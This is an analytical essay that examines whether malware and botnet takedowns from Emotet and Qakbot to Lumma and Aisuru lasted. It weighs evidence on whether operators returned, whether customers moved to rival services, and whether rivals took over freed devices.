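The Qakbot takedown looks less like a lasting success when judged by ransom payments than by Qakbot infections. In May 2025 American prosecutors unsealed charges against Rustam Gallyamov, a Russian they accuse of leading the Qakbot group since 2008. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National and Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted* says that after the takedown he and his partners switched to "spam bomb" attacks, the latest in January 2025. They signed up a company's employees for huge numbers of email subscriptions, then posed as IT staff who could fix the problem and got the employees to run a malicious program or let them into the network some other way.

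The indictment, *United States of America v. Rustam Rafailevich Gallyamov* (2025), lists payments that Gallyamov allegedly received from particular ransoms:

| Date | Ransomware | Payment in bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Conti | 15.25 |
| December 2021 | Conti | 5.07 |
| January 2022 | Conti | 2.28 |
| May 2022 | Black Basta | 4.00 |
| December 2022 | Black Basta | 19.15 |
| March 2023 | Black Basta | 17.98 |
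| *August 2023* | *Takedown* | |
| 17 January 2025 | Black Basta | 19.81 |
| 24 January 2025 | Cactus | 9.42 |

The Black Basta payment in January 2025 was slightly larger in bitcoin than any of the earlier ones, but worth far more in dollars because the price of bitcoin had risen about sixfold since December 2022. The indictment ties each of the six earlier payments to a Qakbot infection, but neither of the two later ones.

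These are allegations, and prosecutors chose the payments as examples, so they don't reveal his total income. There is also a gap of almost two years between March 2023 and January 2025. But if the allegations are true, at least one important customer, Black Basta, was still buying access from the same supplier long after the takedown. Black Basta would not have needed a rival to replace Qakbot, because Qakbot's operators had found a way to provide the same service without a botnet. The FBI's Akil Davis said that the takedown had crippled the botnet but that Gallyamov had turned to "alternative methods".

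Police acted against Qakbot again in May 2025, in the operation that also targeted Trickbot. The Department of Justice also asked a court to order the forfeiture of more than $24 million in cryptocurrency, which it had seized from Gallyamov in 2023 and April 2025. He was not in custody, and the authorities believed he was in Russia.

### DanaBot

DanaBot was another target in May 2025. Its administrators rented out malware for stealing passwords and taking over banking sessions, and customers also used it to install ransomware. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that the FBI identified at least 40 customers who paid $3,000 to $4,000 a month. If 40 customers subscribed at once, the administrators would have earned $120,000 to $160,000 a month. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *16 Defendants Federally Charged in Connection with DanaBot Malware Scheme*, the malware infected more than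 300,000 computers and caused at least $50 million in damage.

American investigators seized DanaBot's control servers, including dozens hosted in the United States, and prosecutors unsealed charges against 16 people. The two alleged leaders they named, both from Novosibirsk, were not in custody. The charges dated from 2022, so unsealing them may have mattered mainly to customers, who learned that investigators had been watching the service for years.

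DanaBot returned just under six months after its takedown. ZeroFox's *New DanaBot Malware Variant Emerges After Takedown* (2025) dates the discovery of a new variant, version 669, to 10 November 2025. Two days later, Paganini's *New Danabot Windows version appears in the threat landscape after May disruption* (2025) reported that the security company Zscaler had identified the variant's control servers and its operators' cryptocurrency wallets. A new version under the old name suggests that the original developers, or at least somebody with their code, were involved. The case for resurgence would be stronger if the new wallets had received money from the old ones.

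Nobody seems to have published a count of DanaBot's victims since its return. Before the takedown, it had an average of 150 active control servers and roughly 1,000 daily victims, according to Team Cymru's *Inside DanaBot’s Infrastructure*. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) ranks DanaBot second in Mexico by number of victims, but the ranking covers all of 2025, including the months before the takedown. ZeroFox overstates DanaBot's losses by counting all 300 servers and 650 domains that police removed, which were the totals for seven kinds of malware.

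### How long they were gone and how large they came back

| Service | Takedown | First known return | Silence | Size after return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trickbot | October 2020 | New spam campaigns, date unclear | Unknown, perhaps very short | Occasional campaigns in 2021, no updates after December |
| Emotet | January 2021 | 14 November 2021 | About 10 months | At least 140,000 machines to restart from, later below its earlier level |
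| Qakbot | Late August 2023 | 11 December 2023 | About 3½ months, but none for the linked phishing | Small campaigns |
| DanaBot | May 2025 | 10 November 2025 | Just under 6 months | No published count |

The silences are only a rough measure of what the takedowns achieved. Qakbot's operators had often stopped sending spam for long periods and returned with new methods, as Help Net Security points out, so they might have been quiet for part of that autumn anyway. A fair test would compare the gap after the takedown with their earlier breaks.

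The most recent comparable figures suggest that none of the four had regained a leading position by mid-2026. The *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) from Spamhaus, which tracks malicious servers, counts 14,952 botnet control servers between January and June. None of the four was among the 20 malware families with the most servers, and the family in twentieth place had only 65. They were also missing from the top 20 in the second half of 2025, when DanaBot returned.

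DanaBot averaged 150 servers a day before the takedown, which would have ranked it sixteenth in the 2026 list. So by this measure it was probably less than half its former size, unless Spamhaus finds many fewer DanaBot servers than Team Cymru does. The ranking is less informative about Qakbot, because Qakbot hid its main servers behind infected computers and its alleged leader went on to make money without a botnet.

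Emotet and Qakbot therefore returned smaller, and DanaBot probably did too. This leaves a larger gap for rivals to fill than the word "resurgence" might suggest. If a service returns at a tenth of its old size, the customers it lost must have gone elsewhere, changed their methods or stopped. The Qakbot payments are a reason not to assume that they went to a rival.

### Dridex, Dorkbot and Upatre

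Four famous botnets are not a fair sample, because a botnet that never came back would attract less attention. Ife and colleagues avoided some of this problem by identifying botnets that police and companies had targeted while Symantec was collecting its download data, then following what happened to each. They still caution that the botnets police choose to attack may differ from the rest.

Their data contained 81.5 million downloads by 12 million users, from 53 weekly samples between October 2015 and September 2016. Each record included the file, the address it came from and the program that requested it. The researchers used these records to map which servers and programs delivered a given malware family each week, and what that malware then installed. They could then see whether the operators had changed their servers, their partners or the amount of malware they distributed.

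The banking malware Dridex grew during its takedown. Authorities redirected its traffic to their own servers for 60 days from 9 October 2015, but the number of servers delivering Dridex kept rising until the end of February 2016. The operators used more servers in the United States and Britain, the two countries leading the takedown. Some copies of Dridex started installing rival banking malware. Ife and colleagues call this behaviour characteristic of defiance, in which offenders who consider a punishment unfair retaliate by offending more.

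There are more ordinary explanations. The authorities may have redirected the servers that controlled infected machines but left the ones that delivered new infections. The operators may also have been replacing earlier losses, since police had arrested one of them in August and Britain's National Crime Agency had acted against the botnet in September, before the data began. Only two of the weekly samples came before 9 October, too few to establish what activity was normal.

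The December 2015 takedown of Dorkbot, a worm that steals data and installs other malware, seems to have had little effect. Dorkbot's server activity fell sharply but briefly, and the number of downloads hardly changed. It could spread through USB sticks as well as servers, which may have helped it survive. The operators moved from a server in Poland to one in France shortly after the takedown, but this may not have been displacement, because they had already been rotating between countries and continued to do so for months.

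The clearest change was in Upatre, the loader that had delivered Dyre. Its activity dropped over the weeks around the Moscow arrests in November 2015. From the following April, its operators relied less on email services and more on a file-hosting site and automatically generated Russian domain names. Ife and colleagues describe this as displacement, but say they can only speculate about causes. The five-month delay makes it hard to attribute the change to the arrests.

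In all three cases, "displacement" refers to operators moving their own business. Ife and colleagues could not tell whether a different operator had taken over the abandoned servers, and they did not measure whether competing malware had gained from the takedowns. They suggest extending the method to look for such replacements. The data may already exist, because Symantec also recorded downloads of other malware families. Researchers could compare those downloads before and after each takedown, although for Dridex they would again have only two weeks of data from before the takedown.

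## When customers move to rival malware

A loader that comes back at a fraction of its old size has probably lost many of its customers, and security companies often assume those customers went to a rival. Soon after the Emotet takedown of January 2021, Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Q1 2021* (2021) reported that other operators had "rushed to fill the void". Researchers made similar claims after the takedowns of Qakbot in 2023 and two large infostealers, Lumma and Rhadamanthys, in 2025.

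The best evidence that customers moved to a rival is a known customer who stops using one service and starts using another. Weaker evidence is somebody spreading the rival's malware exactly as the old service's customers used to, since that person may be one of them. A rise in the rival's infections is weaker still, because the rival may have been growing anyway. A rise in its rank or market share is very weak evidence, because removing a large competitor produces one automatically.

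### After Emotet

Spamhaus named IcedID, Dridex, Qakbot and Trickbot as botnets whose operators sent large volumes of malicious spam in early 2021. Most of them, like Emotet, gave ransomware groups a way into company networks. Spamhaus published no spam counts for these botnets, so it is unclear how much more they were sending than before the takedown.

It did count new control servers, which rose by 24 per cent, from 1,337 in the last quarter of 2020 to 1,660 in the first quarter of 2021. At least some of the increase came from Emotet, the botnet that police had just removed, so the rise is not clear evidence that rivals were expanding. Emotet had more of these servers than any other malware, and Spamhaus attributed this to its own work helping police with the takedown. Another 70 servers belonged to Raccoon and FickerStealer, two new infostealers that were not direct substitutes for a loader.

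According to the security company PhishLabs (2021), Trickbot made up 22 per cent of reported malware in January 2021, but Emotet was running until the 26th, so this figure mostly covers the period before the takedown. ZLoader, another loader, made up 19 per cent between the start of January and 8 February. Reports of it dipped in January and rose significantly in early February, which would fit customers moving from Emotet. But the data covers less than two weeks after the takedown, and ZLoader's activity had swung widely before, disappearing entirely between May 2019 and April 2020.

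BazarLoader, with 10 per cent, had been mostly absent until the last quarter of 2020, so its rise began before the Emotet takedown. PhishLabs thought further growth might mean Emotet's former operators had adopted it. A simpler explanation is that the Trickbot group, which researchers had already linked to Bazar, was using it more.

In Check Point's rankings, as summarised by NetSec.news, Trickbot rose from third place in January to first in February after a large spam campaign. Emotet had been first in January, so its disappearance alone would have moved Trickbot up one place. Trickbot's infections were growing quickly but had not reached Emotet's earlier level.

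Trickbot was a rival to Emotet, but its operators had probably also been Emotet customers, so they lost a supplier in the takedown. Trickbot's February spam campaign may have been an attempt to infect machines itself instead of paying Emotet to do it. In that case, some of Emotet's infections were replaced without any customer moving to a competitor. Neither Spamhaus nor PhishLabs identified a customer who had switched.

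### After Qakbot

The evidence from late 2023 is better. *Are DarkGate and PikaBot the new QakBot?* (Duncan, 2023) describes a large phishing campaign that the email security company Cofense had followed since September, the month after the Qakbot takedown. The senders first spread DarkGate, malware that dates from 2018, and later added Pikabot, a loader that appeared in 2023. Both can install other malware, which is what Qakbot's customers had paid for.

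The senders replied to stolen email conversations, so the recipient saw a familiar exchange with a new link. The link worked only for visitors who met certain conditions, such as using Chrome in the United States. It led to a ZIP file containing a script that downloaded DarkGate or Pikabot. Duncan found this sequence nearly identical to the one in Qakbot campaigns from May 2023, and the links followed a similar pattern.

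This is a copied method, and Duncan concedes that the campaign is difficult to attribute to the people behind Qakbot. Security companies had published detailed accounts of Qakbot's emails, so a competent outsider could have imitated them. The stolen conversations might be better evidence. If the same ones had appeared in both campaigns, the senders would need to have shared a source, making imitation a much less likely explanation.

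Proofpoint reported that TA577, a group that had been one of Qakbot's main distributors, later delivered Pikabot. This is the strongest evidence that customers moved to rival malware after either loader takedown, because it involves a specific group with a known history.

Some senders, however, may have started switching from Qakbot to DarkGate before the takedown. Cofense last reported on Qakbot in late June and first reported on DarkGate in July, but the FBI did not act until late August. Qakbot's operators often took long breaks, so its customers would have had a reason to keep a second loader available even without a takedown.

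Changing suppliers also took some work. Cofense saw the senders try several ways of delivering the malware, including Excel add-ins and Windows shortcut files, before they settled on the script. Duncan thought they might have been testing their options. He called the volume of email high but gave no count, so the campaign's volume can't be compared with Qakbot's at its peak.

Recorded Future found high turnover among loaders after an international police operation against several of them in 2024. Latrodectus expanded, and newer loaders, including CastleLoader and MintsLoader, gained ground in 2025. Ransomware groups could still buy access, but the leading supplier often changed from one year to the next.

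### Lumma at its peak

Lumma's developers began renting out their infostealer in late 2022. Criminals buy logs of stolen data on a website called Russian Market, and by the last quarter of 2024, Lumma accounted for nearly 92 per cent of the logs there that triggered alerts at the security company ReliaQuest.

Lumma may itself have benefited from a takedown. Police disrupted two older infostealers, RedLine and META, in October 2024, and SpyCloud's *Analyzing the Impact of the Operation Endgame Takedown on Rhadamanthys* describes an "explosion" of Lumma infections afterwards. SpyCloud hypothesizes that some customers of a disrupted service quickly move to the next most capable one. But Lumma had been the leading infostealer since August 2024, according to *Analysis of Acreed, a rising infostealer* (2025) by the French security company Intrinsec. RedLine's customers can only have added to a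 rise already under way.

Lumma was also losing users before police acted against it. Intrinsec counted the logs on Russian Market and found that criminals began to leave Lumma around April 2025. A new infostealer called Acreed made most of the gains, while Vidar and StealC made smaller ones.

### The seizure of May 2025

Microsoft and police agencies from several countries acted against Lumma on 13 May 2025 and seized more than 2,300 of its domains. The operators rebuilt within days. They had been hiding their control servers behind Cloudflare, a legitimate internet company, but Recorded Future found that after the takedown they moved most of the servers to hosting companies that tolerate crime.

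Lumma seems to have recovered almost completely at first. Trend Micro's *Shifts in the Underground* (2025) reports that activity was high from June onwards and that new versions of the malware kept appearing. Recorded Future's *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of Lumma's customers published that August, found no sign that they were abandoning the service.

Intrinsec's *Chaos is a ladder* (2026) later described a less impressive recovery, in which the takedown had little effect at first, but more and more customers left because they doubted that Lumma was safe or would keep running. By September 2025, Lumma was sharing first place on Russian Market with Rhadamanthys.

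These accounts may differ because the companies measured different things. Trend Micro tracked infected machines, malware samples and control servers, whereas Intrinsec counted logs on one marketplace. Rapid7, another security company, found that three sellers dominated that marketplace in the first half of 2025. If one of them switched to other malware, Lumma's share of the logs there would fall sharply even if thousands of smaller customers stayed. Lumma probably lost some customers because of the seizure, but most of the visible decline came later.

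### The exposure of Lumma's alleged members

In late August 2025, a website called "Lumma Rats" began to identify five people who allegedly ran Lumma, publishing their passport numbers, bank details, passwords and social media profiles. It accused them of betraying customers and putting profit ahead of customers' safety. Trend Micro thought the amount of detail pointed to an insider or to hacked accounts, and noted allegations that competitors were responsible. On 17 September, Lumma's operators announced that two of their Telegram accounts had been stolen, which made it harder to reach customers.

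Lumma's activity fell at about the same time. Trend Micro recorded a steady decline in new samples and control servers from early September. SpyCloud's *October Cybercrime Update* (2025) reports that new infections fell from 17 September through October. The number of Lumma logs SpyCloud collected fell much less than the number of new infections, which suggests that the decline was real and not the result of SpyCloud losing access to some of the stolen data, a possibility it had considered.

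Two companies with separate data therefore saw Lumma shrink during the exposure campaign, four months after a seizure from which it had largely recovered. The exposure and the stolen accounts explain the decline better than the seizure does, but their effects are hard to separate from each other. The seizure may also have made customers quicker to panic. Trend Micro could not confirm that the website named the right people, but that matters little here because customers only needed to believe that someone had got inside the operation.

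Lumma's customers were soon discussing alternatives on forums and Telegram, and Trend Micro found many who said they had moved to Vidar or StealC. Customers' own accounts are more direct evidence than market share, but Trend Micro does not name these customers or say how many there were. Other malware developers were advertising aggressively to Lumma's customers at the time, so some of those who said they were happy with the switch could have been sellers posing as customers.

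Criminal businesses often try to win customers from a competitor in trouble. After the head of Aeza, a hosting company popular with criminals, was arrested in April 2025, a rival called AnonRDP offered Aeza's customers a 50 per cent discount. Recorded Future could not establish how many accepted.

The Lumma case shows that customers can abandon a service whose servers are working if they stop trusting the people who run it. If competitors did expose Lumma's team, the departures that followed were not displacement as criminologists use the term.

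### Customers who already used several services

A customer found using Vidar after Lumma's decline may have been using it already. Recorded Future followed individual Lumma customers from mid-2024 to mid-2025 and found several who used other infostealers at the same time. One, probably based in Mexico, used Meduza and Vidar. Another, who called himself "suffergrime", appeared to use StealC. Recorded Future thought customers did this partly to protect themselves against takedowns. Using several infostealers seems to be common, as Rapid7 found that most sellers on Russian Market had done so over the years.

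It is harder to tell what a rival has gained when criminals were already using both kinds of malware. Suppose that a criminal infects 60 computers a day with Lumma and 40 with Vidar, then gives up Lumma. If he uses Vidar for everything, Vidar gains 60 infections a day but no new customer. If he stops his Lumma campaigns without replacing them, Vidar gains nothing, but a researcher who saw him using Vidar the following month might report that he had switched.

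Using several services also makes displacement quicker, because a customer who already has a Vidar subscription can carry on almost without a break.

Researchers could measure how much business moved from Lumma to Vidar. Each copy of Lumma contains a code for the customer who ordered it, and Recorded Future used these codes in its study. Researchers could use the same codes to find when a customer's Lumma campaigns stopped, then check whether the web pages that had delivered Lumma started to deliver Vidar. Nobody seems to have published such a study for the autumn of 2025.

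### Rhadamanthys

Rhadamanthys was the first infostealer to grow large after the Lumma seizure. Its share of infostealer control servers rose from about 5 per cent in 2024 to about 30 per cent in 2025, according to Recorded Future. Shadowserver's *Rhadamanthys Historical Bot Infections Special Report* also dates the malware's rise to the months after May 2025. The timing is consistent with Lumma's customers moving to Rhadamanthys, but a rise in share can't confirm that they did.

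Police then acted against Rhadamanthys on 10 November 2025. According to a customer writing on a criminal forum, the developer, known as KingCrete, had built a web panel that set up a customer's servers in a couple of clicks, and customers typed their server passwords into it. He believed that police had hacked the panel and collected those passwords for some time before using them all at once. He found he was locked out of his server and wiped it half an hour later.

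This did more damage to trust than the Lumma seizure had. Customers lost their stolen data, and police alleged that KingCrete had been secretly keeping the most valuable data for himself. About three weeks later, somebody reopened the Rhadamanthys sales site with new contact details. SpyCloud points out that customers could not tell whether this was KingCrete, an impostor or the police. After a small spike in mid-November, new infections fell to almost nothing.

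SpyCloud believes that most Rhadamanthys customers were moving to competitors, especially Vidar. Those who targeted Russia and other former Soviet countries may have struggled to find a replacement, because most rented infostealers are designed not to run on computers there. Rhadamanthys did run there, and two leading Russian-language forums had banned its seller, KingCrete, for allowing it.

### Vidar takes first place

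Vidar has been advertised on the same forum since November 2018. It has been the most common infostealer on Russian Market since November 2025. Intrinsec attributes this mainly to the takedowns of Lumma and Rhadamanthys, but adds that Vidar's developer released version 2.0 in October and cooperated with Telegram channels that sell or give away stolen logs. These channels advertise the malware that produced the logs, so their subscribers can see what other criminals are using.

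The dates help to separate these causes. SpyCloud saw Vidar infections begin to surge around the middle of September 2025. Vidar 2.0 came out on 6 October, and police did not act against Rhadamanthys until 10 November, so neither can have started the surge, but Lumma's collapse began at the right time to have done so. The new version and the Rhadamanthys takedown may have kept Vidar growing, and SpyCloud saw infections continue to increase after the takedown. One Telegram channel did not start advertising Vidar until January 2026, when Vidar was already in first place, so promotion was partly a result of its success.

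The evidence is fairly good that Lumma's customers contributed to Vidar's growth. Vidar's infections rose in absolute terms, the rise began as Lumma's fell, and customers on forums were describing a move from Lumma to Vidar. The evidence that Rhadamanthys's customers also moved to Vidar is weaker, because Vidar's infections were already rising and might have kept rising without them.

Vidar's success is less clear in Recorded Future's figures for 2025. Vidar had more than 40 per cent of the management panels (the web pages where customers log in) that the company found for infostealers, far more than any competitor. But its share of control servers barely changed from 2024, and it stayed in third place, while Lumma was still first with more than 35 per cent. These figures cover the whole year, including several months when Lumma was at full strength.

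The panel figures also reflect the decline of Meduza, whose share fell from more than 40 per cent in 2024 to about 5 per cent in 2025. Recorded Future suggests that the arrest of three suspected Meduza developers in Russia may have caused the drop. But the arrests came in late October, so Meduza must have lost most of its share earlier in the year for some other reason.

StealC also seems to have gained from Lumma's troubles. But its infections had collapsed by spring 2026, so any customers who chose it over Vidar probably had to move again within months.

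### The forecast that Acreed would take over

A seven-year-old infostealer became the market leader after the Lumma seizure, which few people would have predicted at the time. ReliaQuest thought Acreed was the likely successor. Antoniuk (2025) reported in *Acreed infostealer poised to replace Lumma after global crackdown* that ReliaQuest had already ranked Acreed second to Lumma in the first quarter of 2025.

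By the summer of 2025, the forecast seemed to be coming true. Stevens reported in *The Rise of Acreed Infostealer in the Post-LummaC2 Threat Landscape*, written for the security company Bitsight, that Acreed appeared to have become the leading infostealer. Bitsight had counted 50 Acreed logs in April, 864 in May and more than 118,000 in June. Stevens took the increase as a sign that criminals were switching to Acreed, but acknowledged that nobody had confirmed it.

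Bitsight's June figure is hard to believe. *Lumma Persists and Acreed Rises Following Law Enforcement Actions* (Kosak, 2025) cites a count by the security company Flashpoint of about 19,000 Acreed infections on Russian Market from January to late July, compared with 175,000 for Lumma. Rapid7 counted just over 180,000 logs from all infostealers in the first half of the year. Bitsight's figure for one month is about six times Flashpoint's Acreed count for seven, so Bitsight may have counted something other than infected computers, such as individual passwords. Bitsight also saw no Acreed activity in March, although Intrinsec found a log that had been on sale since 14 February. Some of the apparent surge could therefore have come from Bitsight getting better at recognising the malware.

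Acreed provides one of the clearest examples of a seller switching malware. Every Acreed log on Russian Market came from a single account, whose partly hidden name appears as "Nu####ez". Kosak found that this seller had dealt mainly in Lumma logs before starting to post Acreed logs in February 2025, and was posting them regularly by early May. The seller posted more Acreed logs after the seizure, so Acreed's rise was not just an effect of Lumma's falling share. But the switch had begun three months before the seizure, and it involved only one seller, who was among the three largest on the site.

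Acreed's market share had grown to 17 per cent by September 2025, which put it in third place. Intrinsec doubted that it would ever lead, because it appeared to be a private tool that others, including Lumma's customers, could not rent. Vidar later overtook it, and Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) does not include Acreed among the leading infostealers of the first half of 2026.

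Acreed, the failed successor, may also have been connected to Vidar, the real one. Intrinsec traced an Acreed control server to a network that overlapped with Vidar's. The two operations might only have shared a hosting company, but if the same people were involved in both, counting them as separate rivals would be a mistake.

### Lumma's return

Trend Micro's *Increase in Lumma Stealer Activity Coincides with Use of Adaptive Browser Fingerprinting* (2025) dates Lumma's first recovery to the week of 20 October, about five weeks after its operators lost their Telegram accounts. The malware had begun collecting detailed information about each victim's browser, which could help it avoid researchers' test machines.

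The operators seemed less careful than before. New copies of Lumma contained old server addresses, some of which Microsoft had already taken over, and relied on a single working server instead of a constantly changing set, as before. Impostors ran fake Lumma accounts on Telegram. Trend Micro concluded, with medium confidence, that the operators were deliberately keeping a low profile. SpyCloud was still recording low infection numbers at the end of October, so the recovery must have been modest at first.

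Lumma's recovery later became more substantial. Bitdefender's *LummaStealer Is Getting a Second Life Alongside CastleLoader*, from early 2026, describes Lumma as "back at scale", with CastleLoader delivering much of it. Bitdefender does not compare its numbers with those from before the seizure.

In March 2026, a new infostealer called Remus went on sale for $250 to $1,000. Its developer denies that it is Lumma under another name. But Flashpoint's *Remus Stealer* found that the two have similar control panels and arrange stolen files in almost the same way. They hide text in their code by similar methods, and both display a warning if someone runs a copy without first disguising it, an unusual feature that Lumma introduced. Krejsa and Rubín's *Remus* (2026) attributes the program to the Lumma family. The two differ mainly in how Remus contacts its servers.

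The similarities suggest that whoever wrote Remus had Lumma's code. That could be Lumma's own developers, a former member of the team, or someone who bought or stole it. If Lumma's developers are behind Remus, its customers have returned to their former supplier, and Remus counts as a resurgence of Lumma. Otherwise, they have moved to a rival. Flashpoint treats Remus as a Lumma clone and ranks the two together, so its ranking can't be used to measure Lumma's own recovery.

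### Whether rivals gained as much as the old services lost

| Service in trouble | Supposed successor | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | Trickbot | Rise in volume and rank | It had been Emotet's partner and probable customer |
| Emotet | IcedID, Dridex, Qakbot | Large spam volumes | No earlier figures to compare |
| Emotet | ZLoader | Rise in reports | Under two weeks of data |
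| Emotet | BazarLoader | Rise in share | It was growing before the takedown |
| Qakbot | DarkGate, Pikabot | Copied method, and a named distributor for Pikabot | DarkGate reports began before the takedown |
| Lumma | Acreed | A named seller switching | The switch began before the seizure |
| Lumma | Rhadamanthys | Rise in share | No identified customers |
| Lumma | Vidar, StealC | Customers' own reports, and a rise in Vidar's volume | The exposure probably mattered more than the seizure |
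| Rhadamanthys | Vidar | Rise in volume | Vidar's rise began two months earlier |

Even the best-supported cases don't show how much of the lost activity rivals replaced. One seller or distributor can switch while a hundred others give up, and a rival can grow quickly without replacing most of what was lost. None of the companies published a refill ratio or the forecasts needed to calculate one.

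Some signs suggest that the infostealer gap was still partly open in late 2025. When Lumma declined, so did Amadey, a loader that many criminals paid to install infostealers. If Lumma's customers had all moved straight to Vidar and StealC, they would still have needed someone to install the new malware, and Amadey should have declined less. This is only a hint, because Amadey may have lost customers for other reasons. A month after the Rhadamanthys takedown, SpyCloud wrote that the takedown and Lumma's collapse had had "a distinct impact on the total number of new infostealer infections", evidently meaning a fall, though it gave no figure. Recorded Future judged that Vidar and others had only "partially filled" the gap Lumma left.

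The gap may have closed in the following months. Flashpoint counted 7.4 million infected devices in the first half of 2026, up 27 per cent from about 5.8 million in an earlier period that it does not specify. If that period was the second half of 2025, when Lumma and Rhadamanthys both collapsed, the increase could be a recovery from an unusually low level. If it was the first half of 2025, infections had risen above their level when Lumma was at its height.

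A higher total would still not mean that rivals had replaced every lost infection, because the market might have grown even more if Lumma and Rhadamanthys had not been disrupted. SpyCloud is best placed to check this because it already charts daily infections for the five largest infostealers throughout 2025. It could use the months before each disruption to estimate how many infections each infostealer would otherwise have caused.

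## When rivals take over the infected machines

A rival can also gain from a takedown without winning any customers, by taking over the machines that the removed botnet had infected. This kind of refilling most resembles filling an ecological niche, because botnets depend on a limited supply of vulnerable devices. When police remove a botnet that kept others off its machines, a competitor has room to move in.

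The argument assumes that vulnerable devices are scarce, that one infection excludes others, and that the devices stay vulnerable after a takedown. These assumptions seem roughly true of botnets made of routers and cameras, but much less true of those made of TV boxes.

### How a device changes hands

Routers, security cameras and video recorders are easy targets because many run outdated software or still have their factory passwords. Botnet operators continuously scan the internet for them. Much of the malware they use descends from Mirai, a botnet whose creators leaked its code in 2016.

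After infecting a device, an operator has to keep competitors out. Mirai's code kills rival malware and closes the login services that other botnets would use to get in. The practice is older than Mirai. *The Ecology of Malware*, a 2008 paper by Crandall, Ensafi and colleagues, reports that operators of Windows botnets commonly patched one flaw on machines they had infected. The patch made the computer more stable, so its owner was less likely to notice anything, and it shut out other malware that used the same flaw. Gaobot, another malicious program, got in through the same flaw as the Sasser worm and then disabled Sasser.

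When police seize the control server, an infected device keeps running the malware but receives no more orders. Mirai-type malware usually exists only in the device's memory, so a restart erases it, along with whatever was keeping competitors out. The original flaw remains, and the next botnet that scans the address can use it. Roland Dobbins, an engineer at the network security company Netscout, told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that a cleaned device generally gets infected with something else "within minutes of being plugged back in". This is an expert's impression, not a measurement, but it is plausible because operators scan constantly.

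### Competitive release

Ecologists call it competitive release when a species expands because a competitor has gone, as *Chthamalus* did in Connell's barnacle experiment. To show this for botnets, a researcher would need evidence that they compete and that one grew by taking machines another had lost.

Crandall and colleagues tested whether malware competes, using two years of records from a honeypot, a computer set up to attract attacks. They classified attacks into "species" by the port (a numbered channel) each one targeted. They then divided the internet into blocks of up to 65,536 addresses and noted which of eight species had attacked from each of 1,453 blocks. If malware competes, species that exploit the same kind of weakness should appear in the same block less often than chance predicts. They did, and chance alone would very rarely produce so strong a pattern (p < 0.0001). A similar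 test found no evidence that species help each other.

Most of the effect came from two species, the Blaster worm and a group that included Sasser and various botnets. The patching described above might explain it. Alternatively, Blaster made infected computers restart, often several times a day, which may have annoyed administrators into tightening security and blocking both species.

Neither explanation implies that removing one species would help the other. A patched computer stays patched after the botnet is gone, and an administrator who has installed a firewall will probably leave it on. The honeypot data are therefore evidence of competition but not of competitive release. To show release, researchers would have to observe what happens after a removal.

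### Rapper Bot and Aisuru

The removal of Rapper Bot in August 2025 is a better test. Rapper Bot was a botnet for hire that launched denial-of-service attacks from hacked devices. QiAnXin XLab's *Botnets Never Die* reported that it had more than 50,000 machines and attacked over a hundred targets a day. It competed for devices with Aisuru, a botnet built on Mirai's code.

American prosecutors charged Rapper Bot's alleged operator, and the authorities seized its control servers. *Overlords of the Internet* (McMillan, 2025) reports that the takedown freed as many as 95,000 devices. Damian Menscher, a Google engineer, said rival operators raced to take them over and Aisuru got more than a quarter. Dobbins also said the remaining botnets had divided up Rapper Bot's machines.

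This is the best evidence that a rival took over machines after a takedown. Google protects websites from such attacks, so it could notice the same devices attacking under new control. But the figure comes from an engineer's remarks to a journalist, and a published comparison of the two sets of devices would be stronger evidence. The two botnets also seem to have competed earlier, with the opposite result. In August 2025, KrebsOnSecurity reported that, according to the criminal complaint, Aisuru had seemed to shrink while Rapper Bot's infections were rising.

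Rapper Bot's machines explain only a little of Aisuru's later size, however.

| Date in 2025 | Aisuru's reported size | Largest attacks, in trillions of bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| May | | 6.35, then over 11 |
| *August* | *Rapper Bot loses up to 95,000 devices* | |
| 1 September | | 11.5 |
| Mid-September | About 300,000 devices | |
| Late September | | Over 22 |
| 6 October | | 29.6 |
| Late October | At least 700,000 devices | |

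A quarter of Rapper Bot's 95,000 devices is about 24,000, or 8 per cent of the 300,000 that Aisuru had by mid-September. If all 300,000 had contributed equally to the attack of 6 October, those 24,000 would have supplied about 2.4 trillion of the 29.6 trillion bits per second. Even all 95,000 would have made up less than a third of Aisuru's total.

Aisuru had other ways to grow. In April 2025, its operators allegedly broke into a server that the router maker Totolink used to send out updates, and distributed malicious scripts from it. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* describes a surge of new addresses between 3 and 9 October. That was more than a month after the takedown, and if rivals reinfect devices within minutes, few of Rapper Bot's machines would still have been available to take over.

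The size of the attacks is weaker evidence. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* says Aisuru "quickly expanded to fill the gap" and cites attacks of more than 11 trillion bits per second by September. But Aisuru had already passed that level in May, when Rapper Bot was still running. Attacks can also grow without new devices if operators use faster connections or combine several botnets, as they may have done on 6 October.

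### Kimwolf's untapped supply

Aisuru's operators then found a much larger group of devices to infect. In October 2025 they used Aisuru to start a second botnet, Kimwolf, which infected cheap Android TV boxes. These boxes sit behind home routers, so ordinary internet scans can't reach them. But many of them ran software for residential proxy services, which route customers' traffic through home connections so that it looks like an ordinary household's. Kimwolf's operators found a way to attack devices inside the home network through these services.

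Kimwolf had about 800,000 devices by mid-October, according to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*. The botnet later infected more than two million. In CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet’s swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers*, Chris Formosa of the network operator Lumen said the devices were "an untapped population of bots" that no other botnet had been able to reach.

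Formosa also said that the seizure of Rapper Bot had paved the way for Aisuru and Kimwolf to reach full strength. The seizure may have helped by sending them Rapper Bot's customers, or by giving Aisuru enough extra machines to start Kimwolf faster. But it can't have freed the TV boxes if Rapper Bot never had them. In Hutchinson's terms, Kimwolf's operators had enlarged their fundamental niche rather than moved into a competitor's space. Someone who looked only at the totals could easily mistake this for competitive release, because a competitor was removed in August and an enormous expansion followed by the end of the year.

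### After the seizures of March 2026

Lumen blocked more than 550 of the two botnets' control servers over four months from October 2025, but the operators restored service within hours. On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. The four had infected more than three million devices, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* describes an operation against control servers, which would have left the devices as vulnerable as before.

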